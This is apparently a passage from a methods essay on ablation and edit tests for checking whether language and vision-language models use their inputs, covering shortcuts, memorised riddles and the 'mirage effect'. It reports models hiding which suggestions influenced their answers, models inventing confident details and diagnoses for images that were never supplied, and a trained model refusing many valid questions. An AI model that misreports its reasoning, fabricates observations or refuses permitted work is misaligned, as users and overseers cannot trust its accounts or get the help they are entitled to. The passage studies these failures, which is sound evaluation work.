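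| SQuAD v2.0 (reading comprehension) | Passage or question | 98–100% |
| VQA v2 (questions about images) | Image | 64–65% |
| VQA v2 | Question | 89–90% |

The researchers checked 25 image swaps by hand and found that the old answer was still right in four of them, mostly because the answer to a yes-or-no question was "no" for both images. A model that used the image perfectly would therefore score about 84% on the image test rather than 100%. Even after adjusting for this, the models responded less to a new image than to a new question, although the paper's commentary states the opposite.

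Models did not always use a shortcut that was present in the data. On MNLI, a hypothesis-only model reached 62%, compared with 35% for always giving the most common label, and the full-input models were often inattentive to the premise. The reading-comprehension datasets also had strong shortcuts. On SQuAD v2.0, a model scored 98.5% when the researchers replaced the passage with an unrelated one and inserted the correct answer at a random place in it, but models trained on the normal passages were almost perfectly attentive to the passage.

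Accuracy and attentiveness can move in opposite directions. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 labelled 54% of MNLI items correctly and had an attentiveness of 93%. With nine examples, its accuracy rose to 77% but its attentiveness fell to 62%. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the labels, which would help on the original pairs but not on new combinations.

Replacing the premise with an unrelated one is such a crude edit that, as the paper acknowledges, a model could get a nearly perfect score just by checking whether the two sentences share many words. A high score therefore doesn't show careful reading. A model may also score low partly because it is unfamiliar with unrelated pairs. When T5-large was trained on swapped pairs as well as normal ones, its attentiveness on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned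 to use the premise better, or just to answer "neutral" when two sentences have nothing in common.

The tester also has to check that the swap produces the default answer. It did so in only 70% of 50 SNLI cases, so the researchers left SNLI out. SNLI's sentences come from image captions about a few types of people (men, women and children), and readers assume that "a man" and "the person" are the same individual if they can. The two studies therefore never tested the same SNLI items. Their conclusions differ more than their results. RoBERTa-base changed its answer after 73% of the swaps on MNLI and followed about 73% of the hand-written edits on SNLI. The two scores measure different things, but both indicate that the model usually uses the premise but sometimes doesn't.

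An edit test can also check whether models that succeed with the answer options alone ignore the question when they have it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, kept the options and changed the question. For example, two questions might share the options "the sun" and "the rain" but have different correct answers. A model that ignores the question can do no better than 50% on such pairs. To avoid writing new questions, they searched six existing datasets for pairs in which each question's correct answer could be a plausible wrong answer to the other, which gave them 820 questions.

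They ranked 12 language models by accuracy on the original data and on the new set. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. They concluded that the models did not owe their high ranks mainly to shortcuts in the options. That follows if some models rely on shortcuts much more than others. But the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on shortcuts equally, so each model's accuracy on the pairs is better evidence that the model uses the question.

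### Edit tests on newer models

Newer language models still fail some simple edit tests, especially when the original item is famous. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the answer needs no trick.

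Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. A group of 100 people scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the edited versions, so the edited questions were not harder in themselves. In 90.8% of their errors on the edited versions, the models answered as if the question still contained a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped.

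Memorisation probably explains part of the drop. Some models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word when given the first 40% of each. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail the edited version.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, combined an ablation with an edit test. They first removed the written reasoning that three models normally produce before answering, and kept the school mathematics problems that a model still solved in at least one of ten attempts. To test whether the model had calculated these answers internally or remembered them, they changed one number in each problem. The models still gave the old answer to 27–32% of the English problems without written reasoning, and to 16–25% with it.

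About a tenth of the edits had failed to change the correct answer, so these figures overstate how often the models relied on memory. Liu and colleagues infer that the models mostly recalculated, but their score counts only matches with the old answer. An answer that doesn't match could be either the new correct answer or a wrong one. The researchers also reworded the problems without changing the numbers. Without written reasoning, the models then solved 70–86% of the English problems they had solved before, so some of the changed answers in the number test may be due to instability. Counting new correct answers would have given a clearer result.

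Whether a model uses a feature can also depend on how hard the question is. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed values in databases so that they contradicted common knowledge. Models often followed the new values when they only had to read one cell, but relied more on knowledge from training as the questions required more reasoning. At the second level of difficulty, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy was 20 points lower with the edited data than with the original, and Gemma-4-E2B-it's was 32 points lower. A tester who tried only simple lookups could wrongly conclude that these models use the table reliably.

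Asking a model what it used cannot replace such tests. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models questions with a suggested answer and asked them to name any information they had relied on. The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and at most once in four attempts when it was removed. Nine models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The study measured influence by removing the suggestion, so one that only reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway counted as having no influence.

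### How edits go wrong

An edit may change more than the tester intended. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) say that a clean edit must give the feature the chosen value, keep everything else relevant to the answer the same, and produce a text that could have occurred in the training data. They warn that one value may need only a small, natural substitution while another needs a longer or clumsier rewrite. The model may then respond to the length or the clumsiness. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that rewriting a whole passage can also move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach the answer. It avoids this by filling the same templates with real or invented facts.

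Some of the edited riddles are also slightly odd questions. "What do you call a fly with wings?" has such an obvious answer that a reader may suspect a trick or a misprint. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores often fell by more than 50% on elementary problems with subtly changed conditions, and considers whether a model might take the change for a typo and answer the familiar problem. Telling the models that the problems were correct as written helped somewhat, but most of the drop remained, and scores on the original problems generally fell.

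A model can also detect the edit and report it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) put false values into passages to test whether models used them. Some answers gave both the false value and the true one, with an objection that the source seemed wrong. This happened in a quarter of cases for Qwen2.5-14B, once for a model half that size, and never for smaller ones. Such an answer doesn't follow the edit, but it clearly shows that the model read the passage.

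An edit that preserves the meaning can still change a model's answer. *perturber* (2026) gives examples in which small mistakes a user might make turned right answers into wrong ones, even though another language model judged that the meaning was the same. A tester therefore needs a control edit that shouldn't affect the answer and is about the same size as the edit that removes the feature.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build this control into their measure. They study misleading cues, so a model that answers well should *not* follow the edit. They erase an object from a photograph, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask whether the object is there. A model that answers "yes" is probably relying on the scene. Its reliance on the cue is

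$$R=\Pr[\text{wrong after the misleading edit}]-\Pr[\text{wrong after the control}].$$

For the control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the same edited photograph. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to 40% of the questions about erased objects and 10% of the control questions, its reliance on the scene is 30 points. In tests on two models, placebo edits changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so editing marks explain little of the effect. They measured reliance on words pasted onto images in a similar way. Across nine models not used to design it, this second measure closely predicted which ones real handwritten stickers would mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

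Removing a feature can affect a model without changing its answer. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), researchers removed a family history that named the disease myasthenia gravis. This greatly reduced a Qwen model's preference for that diagnosis over the alternatives, but it remained the top diagnosis. The same edit reduced BioMistral's preference by less but changed its top diagnosis. If the answer probabilities are available, they are worth comparing too.

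Features that matter only in combination are the hardest to detect. For the model that answers 1 if either feature is 1, editing one feature has no effect when both are 1. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises earlier studies for varying one concept at a time, which misses such interactions. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, edits several suspected features together when they occur in the same input. A joint edit can't show which of them mattered, so a tester should also edit each one alone.

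To learn which of two redundant features a model uses, the tester has to make them disagree, even though this produces a somewhat unnatural input. Changing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ together in the toy data keeps the input normal, but the predictions of Models A, B and C all change in the same way, so the test can't distinguish between the models.

### Combining the ablation and the edit

The two tests are most informative when the tester runs both on the same items. The table below covers items the model gets right with the full input, after repeated runs to exclude lucky guesses. For the toy models, "follows" means the answer changes to the new value when the tester changes $x_1$ alone.

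Model B appears twice because changing $x_1$ alone affects its answer only when the correct answer is 1. The backup model answers from $x_1$ and uses $x_2$ only if $x_1$ is missing. In the number sequence, a model that answers correctly despite the ablation belongs in the third row if it then answers 40 and in the fourth if it still answers 22.

| After the ablation | After the edit | What the combination supports | Toy models |
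|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Answer follows | The model uses the feature's value and did not make up for its absence. Another solver might. | B, when the correct answer is 1 |
| Lost | Answer does not follow | The loss is no evidence that the model uses the value. The gap itself or a changed default answer may have caused it. | A |
| Survived | Answer follows | The model uses the feature when it is there. The item is solvable without it, through reconstruction or another feature, unless the model remembered the item. | The backup model; C, if the tester retrains after the ablation |
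| Survived | Answer does not follow | The model's answer does not depend on this feature alone. It may come from another feature, a shortcut or memory, and the model may still use the feature in combination with others. | B, when the correct answer is 0 |

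## A full example: questions about images answered without the image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, and developers usually demonstrate its visual ability with its scores on questions about images. Removing the images is an obvious check on those scores. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this check on four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This result supports the claim that the questions don't require the images much better than it supports the other two kinds of claim, that the models don't use the images and that the images add little information.

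### Accuracy without the images

Asadi and colleagues deleted the images and left the rest of each prompt unchanged. For the medical exam questions in MedXpertQA-MM, the prompt still included the instruction to answer "based on the provided medical image" and to select exactly one option. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it has an image can exploit hidden patterns in a benchmark that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. The notice may also just have made the model more cautious. One success is enough to show that an item is solvable without its image, so a tester should try both prompts.

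The 70–80% includes lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so the usual correction makes a large difference:

| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without the images was always higher than the gain from adding them. Guessing makes this nearly inevitable on yes-or-no questions. It isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, where the model's accuracy was 37.9% without the images and rose by 39.9 points with them.

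The share of accuracy kept is also not the same as the share of items that survived. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 641 right with the images and 456 without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. The study doesn't report how many it got right both times, but its other figures set limits. Without the images, three models, including GPT-5.1, all failed on 240 of the questions, and GPT-5.1 got 37 of these right with the images. Its other 604 correct answers with images, and all 456 without, must therefore be among the remaining 802 questions. At least $604+456-802=258$ items survived, and at most 456, which is 40–71% of the 641.

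Those 240 questions remained after a procedure called B-Clean discarded every question that any of the models answered correctly without its image. The audit of 4,751 questions described earlier used the same rule, so guessing inflates the number of questions that seem answerable without the image in both cases. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and all of those would be discarded. On the remaining 240, the three models scored 15–23% with the images, about as well as guessing. The procedure may have kept many flawed or misleading questions along with those that test vision.

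The study's best evidence comes from retraining. Asadi and colleagues trained a small, 3-billion-parameter text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On a private test set, it outscored every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions. Many ReXVQA questions therefore don't require the X-ray, at least for a model that has learned how the benchmark's questions are written.

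Memorization is harder to rule out for the large models. The prompts named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks where the researchers tested the name's effect. The name may have helped the model recall either particular questions or general patterns. Testing the model on questions written after its training ended would help distinguish these explanations.

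The models used images on at least some MedXpertQA-MM questions, since having them raised accuracy by 17–40 points. These results don't show that the models ignore images when they have them. It would take an edit test to find out whether a model used the image on a surviving item.

### Descriptions of images that were never there

The models also described the missing images. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without an image. On average, the models gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude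 Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, each time falsely telling it that an image was attached. It often answered "normal", but it named a disease more often, and its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack.

An invented image counts as a reconstruction only if it matches the real one in the details the question asks about. No reader could work out a number plate from a question that only asks what it is, and a description of heart muscle doesn't match a slide of a kidney. The study measured how often models invented images, not how often the inventions were right.

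### Text patterns or an invented image?

A model might answer correctly without an image in two ways. If an exam question describes a patient's symptoms in detail and asks for the diagnosis, the model may recognise the disease from the text alone. If a question asks only which lung has collapsed, the model may instead form some internal picture of an X-ray and answer from that. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) calls the first mechanism *textual biases* and the second *spurious images*.

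They correspond roughly to "not necessary" and "reconstructed" in the four-way sorting of items. If the text settles the diagnosis, the item is alpha or gamma, depending on whether a reader could also guess what the scan shows. An item is delta if the solver can infer the relevant part of the image and has to use it. If the model invents a collapsed right lung and happens to be correct, the item is beta. The match is loose because the four cases describe items, while Ben-Levi and colleagues describe what happens inside a model, which can invent an image even for a question that doesn't need one.

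To look for the two mechanisms, they ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, with and without images. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if it objected to the missing image. They also reworded each question four times to find pairs of near-identical questions with opposite labels. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations when the image was present.

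Probes trained on these pairs, using the models' main stream of activations, were right 57–75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored 45–67%. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 71–97%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the response without the image helped determine the label.

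The case for two mechanisms rests on differences between benchmarks. The ordinary probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like cases there as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro (university-level questions) and 50% on MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question text changed the smaller model's log-probability of the correct answer, relative to the bare prompt "What is the answer?" The average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro, +0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. They infer that the text of VQA-RAD questions reveals too little about the answer, so the models must be inventing images.

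This is weak support for the split. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, including subject and length, and some of the samples were tiny (18 training examples for one model on MedXpertQA). The probes did not improve when the researchers separated the questions that a person would need the image to answer from the rest. The labels are also doubtful, because a model that reads the image when it is there and guesses when it isn't can give the same answer both times, like the backup model described earlier. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the split a hypothesis and say that testing it will require interventions on the activations.

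### What the training loss leaves open

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train these models. The usual training loss is the average of $-\log p_\theta(A\mid Q,V)$, where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the true probabilities of the answers to some input are $p$ and the model's are $r$, the expected loss on that input is

$$H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r),$$

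which is lowest when $r=p$. The best possible model therefore reaches a loss of $H(A\mid Q,V)$. A model that ignores the image has to give the same probabilities every time it gets the same question, so the best it can do is match how often each answer goes with that question. Its loss is then $H(A\mid Q)$. The gap between the two is

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds to the question.

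Suppose the wording determines the answer to 95% of the training questions, and the rest ask about traffic lights that are equally often red and green. The image adds 1 bit of information on 5% of the questions, or 0.05 bits per question on average. A model that ignores the images can come within 0.05 bits of the best possible loss while only guessing about the traffic lights, so a low loss can't show that a model uses images.

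As Ahmed and colleagues point out, the result doesn't show that training produces such a model. A loss below $H(A\mid Q)$ would prove that a model uses images, because no model that ignores them can get that low. But nobody knows $H(A\mid Q)$ for real questions, and the loss of the best text-only model trained so far gives only an upper limit on it.

Their account of invented images starts from the fact that ordinary training data contain no missing images, so the loss never affects how the model responds to one. They then *assume* that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question:

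$$\Pr(a\mid q,\text{no image})=\sum_v w_q(v)\,\Pr(a\mid q,v).$$

Here $\Pr$ is the probability the model gives to answer $a$, and the weight $w_q(v)$ is the probability it gives to image $v$ for question $q$. If one kind of image has most of the weight, the model answers as if it had seen that kind. People tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the alarming diagnoses.

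The formula also shows why answers alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms in *Mirage Probes*. If bananas are yellow in 90% of the pictures that go with a question, a model that imagines a typical picture will answer "yellow" 90% of the time, and so will a model that has only learned how often "yellow" is the answer to that question. In general, if the weights match the training data and the model reads images correctly, the sum equals the true share of each answer to the question, which is what the best text-only model would output.

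One could have the model describe the missing image, change a detail in the description, and see whether the answer changes to match. That would test whether the model can use the description. It would not prove that the model relies on an internal picture when it answers without being asked for a description, because the edited description adds new text to the input.

### Blank images and wrong images

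As a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The blank image was black, and the wrong one came either from the same domain (another chest X-ray, say) or from another domain. An answer counted as unsupported if the model neither pointed out the problem nor described what the image really showed, or if it described the missing subject as present. On 1,000 new questions with these invalid images, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1% across 15 trained versions of ten models.

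The averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the problem remained:

| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Unsupported answers | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other domain | Unsupported answers | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Unsupported answers | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

False refusals varied widely between runs, from 3.5% to 25.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, 2.9%. But with the correct image, it refused 44.3% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. GPT-5.5 judged the responses, mostly from captions of the images, and was too strict. In a check by human annotators, it counted 39.0% of the responses as unsupported, while the annotators counted 24.6%.

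A further experiment shows why testing with a black image is not enough. Ahmed and colleagues trained one version of the model on correct and black images only. It never gave an unsupported answer about a black image, but it gave one for 91.6% of the wrong images of either kind. It had learned to recognise black images without learning to check whether an image fits the question.

This design provides evidence that a model uses the image, because a model that answers with the correct image and declines with the wrong one must be responding to it. But the model may only be checking that the image is the right sort of picture, which would fit the high rate of answers for wrong images from the same domain. An edit test would show whether it also uses the details, for example by moving a fracture from the left arm to the right and asking which arm is broken. The design doesn't test whether the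 questions require their images, since the trained models decline by default.

### When removing most of the image barely matters

POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. A vision-language model encodes the picture as image tokens and passes them to its language component. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed a random 75% of these tokens, and the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. The paper's heading for this result is "Vision is not Needed", but with no image at all, six of the seven models tested scored 50–51% on POPE, about what guessing would give, and the seventh scored 57%.

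The likely explanation is that the removal was incomplete. Lan and colleagues warn that the image encoder may have mixed information from different parts of the picture, so each remaining token can carry information about the missing ones. When they instead blacked out 75% of the picture before encoding, accuracy fell by 14–19 points across the seven models. Even then, a model may be able to recognise a kitchen from the remaining quarter and guess that it contains a sink.

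POPE questions require the image. The answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" depends on the picture, so it can't be determined from the question alone. The near-chance scores without images also show that the models use the images. The small effect of dropping tokens shows only that the models didn't need most of the tokens.

Lan and colleagues also edited the pictures, replacing the object in the question with an unrelated one. The correct answer was then always "no", but six models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. They probably relied on the rest of the scene, though some may be inclined to say "yes". Asking about an absent object unrelated to the scene in the same edited picture would separate these explanations, as in Mohammad and Younis's control.

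### Benchmarks built to need the image

Some researchers write questions so that models can't answer them without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Without the images, the accuracy of six open models on these questions fell to 1–9%. Accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 40–69% to 5–9%, so the new wording can't be the reason for the drop. Guessing would have produced higher scores on multiple-choice questions, so either most of the questions had no options or the models often declined to answer.

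The collapse in accuracy suggests that the images add information and that the six models use it. It is weaker evidence that the questions require the images, because the researchers didn't run the proprietary models without them. On the hardest questions, five of the six open models scored 10–16% even with the images, so their failures without the images are weak evidence. Reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the generated answers to those questions. A better test would run stronger models without the images, ideally including one trained to answer the questions that way.

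MMMU-Pro shows why this check matters. Its makers had removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models for which Asadi and colleagues give counts still answered 45–50% of its 1,730 questions correctly without the images. After correcting for guesses among four options, the figure is 26–33%. As with SWAG, the filtering worked only against the models used to do it.

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead uses generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as a black banana or a cat towering over a city. Guessing from common sense would give the wrong answer, so a correct answer is better evidence that the model used the image. Five experts checked the candidate questions and removed those whose wording revealed the answer, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger". The best model answered about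 60% of the 4,698 questions correctly, compared with 96.04% for people.

The gap shows that the models often fail on such pictures, but not that they ignore the pictures. A model may use a strange picture but misread it. Counting how many wrong answers match common sense would help tell these cases apart, as would testing the models on an ordinary version of the same scene. The questions also need to be tested without images, because a model that always chose the oddest option might do well without them.

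### Changing the question and keeping the image

*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the image and removed a clue from the question. The benchmark uses 1,933 frames from videos of gallbladder operations. An original question might be "What action is the bipolar performing?", where the bipolar is an instrument that seals tissue with an electric current. The reworded question has the same correct answer, but it calls the instrument only a tool and identifies it by a red box, an arrow, its position or the hand that holds it.

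Five models trained on the original questions lost 3.7–8.0 points of accuracy on the reworded ones. Among four models without this training, three lost between 0.4 and 3.4 points and one gained 1.2. For one of the trained models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, Shin and colleagues also removed the images:

| Question type | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Reworded question, with image |
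|---|---|---|---|
| What the instrument is doing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| What it is acting on | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

For questions about actions, removing the image lowered accuracy by 7 points, and removing the instrument's name lowered it by 50. The first result alone would be ambiguous, since the model might use the image but rely on the name when the image is missing. The second makes this unlikely, because removing the name should have lowered accuracy much less if the model could read the action from the image. The name is reconstructable, since a surgeon could recognise the marked instrument in the image, but the model mostly failed to make up for the missing name.

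The evidence supports the claims that many of the original action questions don't require the image and that this model relies heavily on the instrument's name. It doesn't show that the image adds no information, or that the other four models would keep their scores without it. Part of the 50-point loss may also be input damage, because the model had trained only on questions that named the instruments and had probably seen few surgical images with red boxes or arrows. Training a copy on the reworded questions would show how much of the loss was due to unfamiliar wording. An edit test could then keep the frame but call the bipolar a grasper, so that the name conflicts with the image. If the answer changed to what graspers usually do, the name would be influencing the model's answer more than the image.
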